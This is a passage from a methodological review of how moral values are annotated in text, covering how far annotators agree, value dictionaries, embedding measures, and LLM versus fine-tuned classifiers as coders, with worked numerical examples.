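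The values would have been rarer still in an ordinary sample of tweets. For each topic, a program compared the tweets with a short list of seed words for each value, and the researchers took the 500 closest matches per value plus 500 tweets with unremarkable scores. Tweets that express a value in unusual words were therefore less likely to enter the corpus, which may make word-based labelling methods tested on it look more accurate than they are.

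### Two months of training

Three of the same researchers also worked on a second corpus, with longer texts and a newer codebook. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) selected 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. They trained 27 students for two months with lectures, readings and practice coding, then kept the five most reliable and committed. At least three of the five labelled each comment.

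The new codebook replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. It also adds "thin morality" for judgments, such as "John is a good man", that express approval or condemnation without appealing to a particular foundation. Coders recorded how confident they were and whether the moral message was explicit or implied.

Agreement followed the same pattern as for the tweets. Trager and colleagues describe most of the kappas as low and the prevalence-adjusted figures as medium to high. Choosing the five most reliable of 27 coders should have raised agreement, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low kappas.

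A label can change with the codebook. In the Twitter corpus, a CNN tweet that quotes "No justice, no peace" in a report on a protest was coded as nonmoral. Trager and colleagues use the same tweet in their guide as an example of proportionality.

### What raises and lowers agreement

Low agreement between annotators is common in this field. Reinig and colleagues surveyed annotation projects and found that about half reported an agreement coefficient below 0.5 and only four exceeded 0.7. The highest, 0.91, was for sorting single words from a Chinese moral dictionary. Obi and colleagues report an alpha of 0.85 for *Value Imprint*, which is unusually high by comparison.

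In all the projects with high agreement, coders worked on texts already filtered for moral language. In one study of news articles, coders had an alpha of −0.03 on whether a sentence contained moral language, but 0.85 on which moral foundation it expressed, counting only sentences they agreed were moral. Reinig and colleagues conclude that the hard part is deciding what counts as moral. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), which covers Chinese social media posts, reports high kappa for about half of its topics, perhaps because those topics were explicitly moral.

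That explanation is only partly right. Keeping only the sentences that coders agree are moral also removes many ambiguous ones, which would raise agreement on the foundations even if deciding whether a sentence is moral and deciding which foundation it expresses were equally hard. In the Twitter corpus, coders of the Baltimore protest tweets agreed more on the nonmoral label (0.57) than on any of the ten values (0.33 at most). For tweets about All Lives Matter, agreement on the nonmoral label was only 0.02.

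Agreement also depends on the number of categories. Three coders read a tweet warning that someone was engineering a "race war". Two labelled it harm, and the third labelled it care and fairness. With ten categories, the third coder disagrees with the others on every label. If care and harm are merged into one foundation, all three agree on it and differ only over fairness. Merging raises agreement but discards the difference between praising kindness and condemning cruelty.

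Forcing coders to choose one value makes agreement harder. Hoover and colleagues sometimes asked coders to name a text's main value as well as any secondary ones. The coders agreed well enough on which values were present but much less on which was dominant, so the researchers recommend a separate yes-or-no decision for each value. A scheme that allows only the most prominent value, like Chetvergov and colleagues', depends entirely on judging which value is dominant, the harder of the two tasks.

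When a value is implied, coders have to guess what the writer meant. One example in the coding guide for the tweets is a message that calls everything happening with abortion "reprehensible". A secular liberal might mean that women are losing their rights (fairness), while a conservative Christian might mean that abortion is a desecration (purity). Under the guide, coders should rely mainly on explicit signals and infer the writer's intention only when they can strongly defend the inference. This helps coders agree, but they will miss some values that a reader who knew the writer would recognise.

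Longer texts should help because they give more context, but coders often did not see the posts that Reddit comments were replying to. Even a long comment can be ambiguous without the original post, as can an AI response without the user's question.

Coders who change their labels after discussion or share a background can agree more without labeling more accurately. Ten of the 13 Twitter coders described themselves as liberal to some degree, and two as conservative. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, the Twitter coders averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity. The Reddit coders also leaned liberal and came from richer families than the average American.

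Agreement also depends on whether coders describe a text or judge it. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of online "canceling", reports an alpha of 0.501 for a comment's stance and 0.222 for whether the comment was acceptable. Value labels are meant to describe a text, but coders may judge it instead if the codebook doesn't distinguish the two.

### Error or perspective

Some researchers treat disagreement between coders as error that better instructions and training should reduce and a majority vote should remove. A survey by Reinig and colleagues gives good reasons for this view. Fewer than half of the 54 papers that released a dataset or dictionary published their guidelines, and about half of the available guidelines ran to a page or less. The survey also quotes a Reddit comment that calls both Bernie Sanders and Marine Le Pen's supporters racist. One trained coder labelled it equality,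 another chose care, purity and equality, and a third chose loyalty and authority. The coders may have been reacting to single words, with "racist" suggesting equality and "supporters" suggesting loyalty. In another comment, one coder seems to have labelled the values of the politician under discussion while the others labelled the writer's. A codebook that specified whose values to code would prevent that kind of disagreement.

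Hoover and colleagues argue that no objective standard exists for the moral meaning of a text, and that the nearest substitute is consensus within some group. If trained coders can't agree that a tweet expresses purity, the link between that tweet and purity may be weak, and the disagreement is worth recording. They want training to give coders shared concepts without "fabricating agreement".

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, tested whether disagreement between coders in the Twitter corpus follows a pattern. They trained one classifier to give the same answer for every coder and another to predict each coder's label. Measured against the coders' original labels, the first classifier had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 62.6 out of 100, and the second had 72.8. The gains were largest for purity and authority. Random slips can't be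 predicted this way, so some of the disagreement must come from stable differences between coders.

Stable differences between coders aren't necessarily moral ones. A simpler version of the classifier, which learned only how inclined each coder was to choose virtue, vice or neither, scored 66.8. Ren and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced those learned tendencies with a count of how often each coder had used each label. Part of the pattern may be that some coders need less evidence than others to label a tweet. The researchers had no access to the coders' politics or moral views, so they couldn't check whether either explained the differences.

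They also found lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness, and took this as a sign that the first three are more subjective. The lower agreement could also reflect how rarely coders used those labels, because alpha tends to be lower for rarer labels even when coders are equally skilled. Coders used a purity label in 9% of their judgments and a care label in 20%.

Both views are right about some of the disagreement. A coder who labels the wrong person's values has made a mistake, and correcting it loses no information. But the abortion message supports two readings, and a single label would hide one of them. A published majority label doesn't show which kind of disagreement the coders had. The individual votes at least show where they disagreed, so researchers can reread those texts.

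### Any coder, most coders or all of them

Suppose five coders read 100 AI responses and mark those that express care, and a program labels the same responses. Most users of a dataset want one label per text, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the coders' votes.

| Coders who marked "care" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 60 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Responses the program labelled "care" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

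Fleiss' kappa for the five coders is 0.48. The program labelled 20 responses. How good it looks depends on the rule:

| Rule for the reference label | Responses with "care" | Program's precision | Program's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any coder (at least one) | 40 | 90% | 45% |
| Majority (at least three) | 17 | 60% | 71% |
| All five | 6 | 25% | 83% |

If a response counts as caring when any coder labels it that way, the program applies the label too sparingly and misses more than half of the caring responses. If all five coders must agree, it finds nearly all of them but applies the label far too often. The program and the coders are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule. The rule also changes the estimate of how common care is, giving three figures that range from 6% to 40%.

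Researchers use different rules on the same data. Hoover and colleagues count a value as present if at least half of the coders marked it, so two out of four are enough. Four people coded most of the election tweets. In that topic, 2,979 of the labels assigned under this rule came from an even number of coders, and 60.7% of those were ties. So about 1,800 of the topic's 3,382 moral labels, more than half, were marked by only half of their coders.

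*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), which trained classifiers on both corpora, instead counts a value as present if even one coder marked it. The reasoning is that people are more likely to overlook a value than to see one that isn't there, and that a majority rule would leave too few training examples.

That argument works only if the value is fairly common. Suppose five coders each miss a value in 20% of the texts that express it and wrongly see it in 2% of the rest, with independent errors. If 30 of 1,000 texts express the value, the "any coder" rule finds all 30 but also labels about 93 others, so three-quarters of its labels are wrong. A majority rule finds 28 with almost no false labels, and requiring all five coders to agree finds only 10. With three such coders and a value that appears in 20% of texts, about a fifth of the labels from the "any coder"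 rule would be wrong, which may be tolerable for training.

The majority rule does well here because the errors are independent and every text has a correct answer. If most coders miss the same thing, the majority label will be wrong even if another coder noticed it.

### Trained coders and crowd workers

Training students for months is expensive, so many projects hire crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. In the survey by Reinig and colleagues, 20 of the papers that released a resource used trained annotators and 14 used crowdsourcing.

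The largest crowd project on Schwartz's values began with *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), which released 5,270 arguments from four geographical cultures with value labels. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) added 4,780 more for ValueEval, Touché's 2023 competition. Three workers read each argument and answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 values. Only the 27 people who had passed the original project's selection process could label the new arguments, and 13 of them did.

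In this design, workers answer a separate question about every value, so they can't forget one, but they have little time for each. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), workers on the 5,270 arguments spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per question. All the workers came from a Western background, although the arguments did not.

For the newer arguments, the researchers combined the votes with MACE, a program that estimates how trustworthy each worker is and gives the better ones more weight. They then checked 727 arguments themselves and changed labels where necessary, so the final labels mix the crowd's judgments with their own. The 727 included arguments on which MACE was almost evenly split and two special test sets, where conclusions that mentioned values had confused some workers.

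These projects don't show whether trained coders or crowd workers agree more, because the two groups coded different texts with different frameworks. The groups are also suited to different questions. Trained coders can apply a theory's definitions and distinguish, for example, equality from proportionality. Crowd workers are closer to ordinary readers. A large, varied crowd can show how differently the public understands a text, but 13 selected workers or 13 students from one university can't.

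Trained coders' labels are most useful for checking a program on texts where all the coders agreed. If a program misses the value "care" in a response where five independent coders marked it, the program has probably made a mistake. If the coders split three to two, a mismatch is only weak evidence about the program's accuracy. It helps to report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided texts, and to compare the program with each coder as well as with the pooled label. Pooling cancels some of the individual coders' mistakes, so a program may agree better with the pooled label than the coders agree with one another.

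A program can match trained human coders and still produce unreliable labels. On a typical topic in the Twitter corpus, a program whose kappa with individual coders was 0.20 for purity would be about as consistent as another trained student, but that agreement is too low to rely on a single purity label from either one.

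## How do value dictionaries work, and where have they failed?

Trained coders disagree about values even after months of practice. With a dictionary method, a program applies the same word list to every text, so that disagreement does not arise at the labelling stage. Human judgment still shapes the labels, because someone must first decide which words belong to which value.

### How the word lists were made

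Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) in 2009. They drew its 295 words and word stems from thesauruses and their own discussions, as Stecker and Hopp (2025) recount in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*. A stem matches any word that begins with it, so "cheat*" matches both "cheated" and "cheating". Each of the five foundations has a list of virtue words and a list of vice words.

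Graham and his colleagues tried the dictionary on sermons from liberal and conservative churches in the United States. As they expected, liberal sermons used more words for care and fairness, and conservative sermons used more for loyalty, authority and purity. Coders who didn't know which church a sermon came from then rated the passages around the listed words, and their ratings supported the counts. But *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) points out that Graham and his colleagues had found no distinctive moral content when they applied the dictionary to speeches from Republican and Democratic conventions. Graham's group chose sermons because preachers discuss morality openly. Many later users have ignored this limit and treated the dictionary as a validated tool for any text.

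Jeremy Frimer and colleagues enlarged the list to 2,103 entries in version 2.0 (MFD2). They chose new seed words for each foundation and had a program suggest words with similar meanings. To validate the list, they asked crowd workers to write essays about particular foundations. This is an easy test because someone asked to write about loyalty will probably use the word "loyal".

The extended version (eMFD) was built with crowd workers instead of experts. According to Rehbein and colleagues, 557 workers read US newspaper articles and highlighted passages that expressed a given foundation. A word's score for a foundation is the probability that readers looking for that foundation highlighted it. If readers looking for care saw the word "shelter" 100 times and highlighted it 30 times, its care score would be 0.30. Each of the 3,270 words has a score for all five foundations, plus sentiment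 scores that separate virtue from vice. The scores reflect how ordinary readers react to words in context, but a neutral word's score also rises whenever it appears in a highlighted passage. The developers tested the eMFD on other news articles, where it separated partisan outlets roughly as the theory predicts. It was also better than the older lists at predicting how often people shared an article, though it explained only about 3% of the variation.

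None of these lists covers Schwartz's ten values. Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues built one that does, described in *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*. They started with 3,749 value words and synonyms from an earlier study, the 271 words in Schwartz's questionnaires, and the 20,000 most common words in a Google database. At least two experts assigned each word to a single value or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then checked which words for the same value tended to occur in the same texts, using four collections (fiction, personal blogs, political blogs and essays). They kept the 1,068 words that passed in at least two.

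The Personal Values Dictionary counts references to a value, favourable or not. "Safe" and "danger" both count as security, on the assumption that people who care about security use both words more often. To score a value, a program subtracts the frequency of value words overall from the frequency of the words for that value, so a text scores high on security only if it mentions security more than other values.

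Ponizovskiy and colleagues compared these scores with the writers' own answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. In essays about the writers' values and past week, the scores and answers correlated significantly for seven of the ten values, at 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts, they correlated significantly for six, at 0.10 to 0.16. They did not correlate significantly for power, security or conformity in either kind of text. Even the highest correlation, 0.31, means word counts account for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers.

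The researchers also tested whether the dictionary could recover a person's ranking of the ten values. After they removed what most people's rankings have in common, the match averaged 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. In an earlier study, people who knew someone well reached 0.66 by the same measure.

These tests use questionnaires to check whether people who often write words like "danger" care about security, but a value label on an AI response is a claim about that particular response. Nobody in this part of the study judged whether a particular post expressed security, so precision and recall can't be calculated from the correlations.

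### Scoring the same reply in different ways

A word list produces a label only after someone chooses a scoring rule. For example, a toy dictionary might have two entries, "harm" for care and "cheat*" for fairness. The reply about revenge reads: "I won't help you harm him. If he cheated, report it to your manager." It has 14 words and one match for each value.

Rehbein and colleagues compare two common rules. The first comes from the original MFD and the second from software released with the eMFD:

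score per 100 words = 100 × matches for the value / all words in the text

share of moral words = matches for the value / matches for all values

The reply scores 7.1 per 100 words for both care and fairness, and each value has a 50% share. Adding 14 words that match nothing, such as "The staff handbook lists her office hours, and the form takes about ten minutes," doubles the reply's length and halves both scores, but the shares stay the same. If the 14 added words are instead "Say when he cheated, who saw him cheat, and what the cheating cost you", care has the same score per 100 words as in the neutral version, but its share falls to 20%.

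| Text | Words | Care per 100 words | Fairness per 100 words | Care share | Fairness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 14 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 50% | 50% |
| With neutral sentence | 28 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 50% | 50% |
| With sentence about cheating | 28 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 20% | 80% |

The refusal to harm the colleague is identical in all three texts. The first rule measures how much of a text consists of care words, and the second measures how care compares with other values. A 500-word recipe that contains "harm" once and no other value words scores 0.2 per 100 words under the first rule, but care has a 100% share under the second. Rehbein and colleagues complain that researchers rarely explain why they chose one rule over the other.

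A third rule assigns a label whenever a text contains at least one listed word. All three versions of the reply would receive both labels. This rule is more likely to falsely label longer texts. If each word had a 1% chance of an accidental match, a 14-word reply would have a 13% chance of a false label and a 280-word reply would have a 94% chance. AI responses are often several hundred words long.

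Text preparation also changes the result. Many programs first delete stop words, common words such as "the" and "you". Deleting them from the original reply can leave only "help", "harm", "cheated", "report" and "manager", which raises the care score from 7.1 to 20 per 100 words. The deleted words may include "won't", since stop-word lists often contain negations.

### Measuring similarity instead of counting

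Some methods replace exact matches with similarity of meaning. They use word embeddings, in which a program represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, based on the contexts in which people use the word. Words from similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

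The term a · b is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

Distributed Dictionary Representations (DDR) compares the average vector of a few seed words for a value with the average vector of the words in a text. Contextualized Construct Representations (CCR) compares whole sentences with statements from a psychological questionnaire, such as the purity statement that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody gets hurt. Both methods can give a care score to "Sit with her until the fever breaks", which contains no obvious care word.

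The drawback of DDR is that it gives nearly every text some score for every value. In the corpus of political manifestos that Stecker and Hopp scored, DDR scores averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Scores for different foundations mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.9, so a text that ranked high on care usually also ranked high on authority and purity.

### Eighteen German texts

Rehbein and colleagues tested dictionaries against human readers on party manifestos for the 2021 German election. They used six parties' passages on immigration, culture and the media, which gave them 18 texts totaling 17,881 words and punctuation marks.

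Two linguistics students marked every passage that presented a value, an action or a goal as moral or immoral. Four trained coders then assigned up to two foundations to each marked passage. All four agreed on a label for about half of the passages, and at least three agreed for 80%. The researchers kept the labels with at least three votes and scored each of the 18 texts on each foundation.

The scores based on the two students' passages correlated at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. Such high correlations are easier to reach than high kappas for moral tweets, where agreement was low, because disagreements about single passages partly cancel out when researchers add up the results over a whole text. Both sets of scores also appear to use the same foundation labels from the four coders, so the correlation mainly shows that the students found moral passages in the same places.

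The researchers then scored the texts with the MFD, the MFD2, the eMFD and both the German and English versions of the Multilingual Moral Political Dictionary (mMPD), a set of word lists for political language. They machine-translated the manifestos for the English lists. The coders found no purity in the texts, which left four foundations to compare. No dictionary correlated significantly with the human scores on all four. The English mMPD came closest, with significant correlations for care, fairness and loyalty but not authority. The German version, which the researchers applied to the original text, had only two significant correlations, both weak.

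These results are per 100 words. When the researchers used the share of moral words instead, almost no significant correlations remained, either with the human scores or among the dictionaries. The partial success of the English mMPD therefore depended on the scoring rule.

Eighteen texts are too few to show that a dictionary is unrelated to human judgment. With a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and a study would miss a true correlation of 0.40 more than half the time. For most comparisons with the coders, Rehbein and colleagues report significance levels but not correlations, so readers can't tell a correlation just short of significance from no correlation at all. The study shows that none of these dictionaries could replace the coders on these texts, but its results aren't enough to rank the dictionaries reliably or show how they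 would do on other material.

Its analysis of individual passages is more informative because it shows what the dictionaries missed. Rehbein and colleagues report that only about a fifth of the moral passages were abstract value terms such as "freedom" or "justice", but their published counts give about 9% for one student coder and 21% for the other. Most of the remaining passages described actions and goals in ordinary language. The coders saw care in "the right to family reunification", fairness in "barrier-free accessibility" and loyalty in a promise to preserve Germany's cultural identity. The fairness and loyalty word lists matched neither of the last two passages.

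### Six instruments, 810 manifestos

Stecker and Hopp worked on a much larger scale. They collected 810 manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries, written in English, German, Dutch or Spanish, and scored the English versions with six instruments. Three were dictionaries (MFD, MFD2 and eMFD), two were embedding methods (DDR and CCR), and one was MoralBERT, a set of classifiers fine-tuned on human-labelled social media posts. All six are meant to measure the same five foundations. Hopp also led the development of the eMFD, so he is not an outside critic of such tools.

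Kendall's tau measures how closely two instruments agree in ranking the manifestos. It is the share of manifesto pairs that both instruments rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Averaged over the foundations, tau was close to zero for most pairs of instruments. The clear exception was the MFD and MFD2, which share much of their vocabulary. CCR also agreed slightly with the eMFD and MoralBERT.

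Instruments that don't agree with one another can't all be accurate. For ordinary correlations, if several measures are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with the truth can add up to no more than 1. If one of them correlates with the truth at 0.9, whose square is 0.81, the squares for the others can total at most 0.19. Kendall's tau, which is used here, works differently, so this limit is only a rough guide, but it suggests that at most one or two of these instruments can be very accurate on manifestos.

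We can't tell from the study which ones, because nobody had labelled the manifestos for moral foundations. The closest thing to a human reference was the codes for "traditional morality" assigned earlier by the Manifesto Project, which maintains the corpus. CCR matched them best, but those codes record a party's position on one group of issues, so a good match doesn't show that CCR can identify care or fairness.

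Stecker and Hopp repeated an earlier study of party ideology with 92 manifestos to test whether the choice of instrument affects conclusions. Experts had placed each party on a scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Parties nearer the traditional end used less fairness language according to the MFD, but more according to CCR. The eMFD and DDR mostly showed no relationship between ideology and any foundation. A researcher using only the MFD or only CCR would not have known that the other gave the opposite result.

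Word counting can't be the only cause, since MoralBERT takes context into account, yet its scores disagreed with the dictionaries' and barely agreed with CCR's. Part of the reason may be that MoralBERT was trained on social media posts, which differ from manifestos. The foundations may also be defined so loosely that each team's tool measures a slightly different concept. Translation adds more error. When the researchers used a translated MFD to score a manifesto in its original language, the correlations with the scores for the English text ranged from 0 to just over 0.5.

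### Dictionaries against trained coders

In *A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts*, Macanovic and Przepiorka (2024) had a human label for every text, which the manifesto study lacked. They used four collections: buyers' reviews from an illegal online market, coded for the writers' motives; election tweets from the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus; Reddit posts coded for emotions; and tweets coded for hate speech. They built or trained their methods on 80% of each collection and tested them on the rest.

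Besides ready-made dictionaries, they tested custom ones that a program built from the coded texts. For joy, for example, the program listed words that occurred much more often in texts the coders had marked as joyful than in the others. A text received a label if it contained at least one listed word. The figures below are F-scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect match.

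| Task | Texts | Best ready-made dictionary | Best custom dictionary | Best fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motives in reviews | 2,000 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Moral values in tweets | 3,832 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Emotions in Reddit posts | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Hate speech in tweets | 24,783 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Labelling moral values was the only task where a ready-made dictionary did about as well as the custom ones. Macanovic and Przepiorka attribute this to how well the dictionary matched the task, since experts had developed both around the same theory. The dictionary scored 0.49, while GPT-4 scored 0.41 when given little more than the names of the values, though newer language models have since overtaken GPT-4. Even so, 0.49 is a poor score. A labeller with 49% precision and 49% recall would get the same score, and about half of its labels would be wrong.

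The coders of these tweets often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible labels. But the tweets were selected for the corpus using seed words, which probably helps a dictionary. The fine-tuned classifier had the advantage of learning from the same coders whose labels it had to reproduce, though the custom dictionaries had that advantage too and still scored well below it.

Dictionaries failed mostly by assigning too many labels. On the moral tweets and the Reddit posts, the ready-made lists found many of the labels the coders had assigned, but they added many more false ones than the custom lists or the classifiers did. Overall accuracy can be high despite these false labels. The ready-made moral dictionary matched the coders on 87.5% of its decisions, mainly because most values are absent from most tweets.

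The same tendency to assign labels freely helped with rare categories. Some motives appeared in only a few percent of the reviews, and the fine-tuned classifier missed three of these motives completely. The custom dictionary found many of the missed cases but also produced many false positives. Macanovic and Przepiorka therefore suggest using custom dictionaries alongside classifiers when a rare category, such as purity in many datasets, matters.

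### Why word counts go wrong

None of these studies tested conversations with AI assistants. The chat examples below are invented, and their implications for alignment datasets are inferred from failures in other kinds of text.

The toy dictionary ignores negation, so it gives "I won't help you harm him" and "I'll gladly help you harm him" the same care score and can't distinguish a refusal from an offer. A dictionary that separates virtues from vices labels both sentences as harm, while one that merges them labels both as care, which is right for the refusal only by luck. A response that describes the revenge in neutral words, such as "Send his client list to a competitor from his laptop", gets no label. If annotators usually chose refusals in a set of preference pairs, the chosen responses could therefore contain more harm words than the rejected ones. A program could ignore listed words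 that closely follow "won't" or "not", but it would still misread "Harming him is something I refuse to do."

Counting words from a value dictionary can attribute a quoted view to the person quoting it. Rehbein and colleagues cite a conservative German politician who told parliament that the Greens had called for "fair digital markets" a year earlier. In a word count, "fair" is treated as evidence of the speaker's values, although the concern for fairness was the Greens'. AI assistants often repeat a user's words in a similar way. Suppose a student asks whether reusing an old essay is cheating, and the assistant begins, "You're asking whether reusing an essay is cheating", then explains where to find the university's rules. The reply gets a fairness label because it repeats the word "cheating". If both responses in a preference pair repeat the question, the label reflects the topic and doesn't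 explain why an annotator preferred one of them. If only the longer response repeats it, the two responses get different value labels because of a difference in style.

Value dictionaries can mislabel text because they match words regardless of their sense. In the German manifestos, the Green party got a surprisingly high authority score from the MFD, partly because the word "legal" appeared in a sentence saying that non-profit journalism needs legal certainty. The purity list matched "sickness" in a passage about sick leave for artists. Such errors would be common in programming requests, which many people send to AI assistants. A dictionary that lists "kill" under care and "authority" under authority would assign two moral labels to the software instruction "Kill the parent process, then contact the certificate authority."

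A word can also keep its usual meaning but express a different value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues expected Democratic manifestos in the United States to refer to self-direction more than Republican ones, as surveys of left-wing voters might suggest, but they found the opposite. They suspect that Republicans use words like "freedom" to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership, which would make the underlying value closer to tradition. The same problem arises when a chat user writes "I want the freedom to raise my children the way my grandparents did".

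People often express a value without naming it, as in most of the moral passages in the German manifestos. An assistant might tell a worried parent, "Stay with her tonight, and ring the doctor if the fever climbs." Most readers would see care in that advice, but a list of words like "care", "harm" and "compassion" would not match it. The list would match "Compassion is one of the core themes of the novel". A team that selected training pairs this way could end up with responses that discuss care but few that show it.

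Words that work in one kind of text can fail in another, a problem called domain shift. Graham and his colleagues found this when they moved between sermons and convention speeches. In Macanovic and Przepiorka's comparison, the weakest emotion dictionary linked joy to words such as "whimsical" but lacked informal ones such as "awesome", which Reddit users prefer. In chat data, standard refusals can cause a similar problem. If a developer changed its model's usual wording from "I can't help with harmful requests" to "I can't help with that", the loss of the word "harmful" would sharply reduce the number of care labels, even though the model still refused the same requests.

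Negation, quotation and unrelated word senses lead dictionaries to add false labels, while they miss values that the text only implies. In a large dataset, these errors can roughly cancel out, so the estimated prevalence of care looks plausible even though many individual labels are wrong.

### What dictionaries are still good for

Anyone can trace a dictionary label to the word that triggered it. Rehbein and colleagues looked up the matches to find out why the Greens scored high on authority, and a team with the same problem could remove "legal" from the list and rerun the count in minutes. Explaining a fine-tuned classifier's decision takes specialised tools and leaves more doubt.

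Dictionaries are also cheap, and the same list will give the same labels in ten years if the team publishes the version of the list, the scoring rule and how it prepared the text. By contrast, Macanovic and Przepiorka note that OpenAI usually retired specific versions of its GPT models within a year of release, which made it difficult to repeat work that relied on them. Repeatability doesn't show that labels are accurate, but it lets other researchers find and correct mistakes.

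Value dictionaries are a sensible way to search for candidate examples, because people make the final decision. Suppose 1% of 100,000 responses express purity, and a dictionary flags 60% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 5,550 responses, of which 600, or 11%, express purity. A coder who reads 1,000 flagged responses will find about 108 examples, compared with about 10 in a random 1,000. The dictionary still misses 400 responses that express purity, probably in unusual words, so a team that wants varied examples needs to search in other ways too.

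Random errors matter less when dictionaries are used to estimate averages over large amounts of text, such as whole datasets or the writing of groups of users. Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that even small correlations can therefore support useful estimates of differences between groups. This works only if the dictionary makes similar errors in each group. Suppose care is present in 10% of the responses in one dataset and 20% in another, and a dictionary finds 60% of the caring responses in both. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the remaining responses in both, it flags 15% and 20% of responses overall, which understates the difference but gets the order right. If it wrongly flags only 2% of the remaining responses in the second dataset, perhaps because refusals there are worded differently, the totals are 15% and 13.6%, and the dataset with less care appears to have more. Checking a few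 hundred random responses from each dataset by hand would reveal a difference in error rates that large.

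## How close do language models come to trained coders?

Language models process whole sentences, so unlike dictionaries, they can usually distinguish a refusal to harm someone from an offer to do it. In several recent tests, language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. How good that makes the models' labels depends partly on how researchers combine the coders' conflicting judgments into a reference label.

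### Setting up an LLM annotator

*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of value labelling across 16 datasets, builds the prompts for its LLM annotators from four parts: the task, the instructions, the text to label and the answer format. The prompts can also include definitions of the values and labelled examples. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot, and one with a few examples is called few-shot.

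*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) uses a short zero-shot prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert in moral psychology and asks it to answer "true" or "false" for each of the five moral foundations in a fixed, machine-readable format. The prompt names the foundations but doesn't define them.

A text goes unlabeled when the model answers in the wrong format. When Chetvergov and colleagues tested 21 models on Russian texts, one gave a usable answer only 57.7% of the time, and they left it out of their main analysis. Content filters also leave texts unlabeled. Skórski and Landowska report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the tweets in an extra experiment, citing abusive or sexual language. Moral vices such as harm and degradation are probably common in such tweets, so the remaining labels would understate their frequency.

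Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Skórski and Landowska set it to 0.30, which allows some variation. A team can label each text several times and take the most common answer, or use the share of "true" answers as a rough measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues get such a measure from a single run. They look up the probabilities that the model gave to answering "1" (present) and "0" (absent), and rescale them:

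score = probability of "1" / (probability of "1" + probability of "0")

With a score, the team can choose its own cut-off. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes some false labels but also some correct ones.

The same model can give different labels when the prompt or temperature changes. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) therefore defines an LLM coder as a particular combination of model version, prompt and sampling options. An agreement figure applies only to the combination tested.

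### How a fine-tuned classifier differs

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples and has no prompt. Researchers usually start with an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a fairly small language model that converts text into numbers instead of writing a reply. They add an output layer that gives a probability for each value, run thousands of human-labelled texts through the model, and adjust its weights whenever its output differs from the human label. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* describes five such classifiers, one per moral foundation, built from 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments.

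A classifier that never assigns the labels for rare values can still make few errors in training, so Trager and colleagues weight each example in inverse proportion to how common its label is. Their Reddit corpus has 2,032 comments with a majority label of care and 323 with purity, so a mistake on a purity comment counts about six times as much as a mistake on a care comment.

A team can change an LLM annotator's definitions just by editing the prompt. Changing a classifier's definitions means relabelling texts and retraining, because the definitions are implicit in its training labels. But the classifier also learns the coders' unwritten habits, such as how strong a hint of loyalty they needed before they marked it. This raises its score when the same coders supply the reference labels.

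### Prompting against fine-tuning

Trager and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on their Reddit corpus. They prompted two LLMs with eight billion parameters (adjustable internal weights) each, Llama 3 and Ministral, first with no examples and then with five. They also fine-tuned Llama by training only a small set of added weights, and fully fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model. The table shows the best F1 score for each value, measured against the coders' majority label.

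| Value | LLM, no examples | LLM, five examples | Fine-tuned Llama | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Equality | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Proportionality | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Thin morality | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

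BERT outperformed both LLMs on every value, and adding five examples to the prompt barely improved the LLMs' results. But both LLMs date from 2024 and were small even then, so these results are weak evidence of what a leading model can do.

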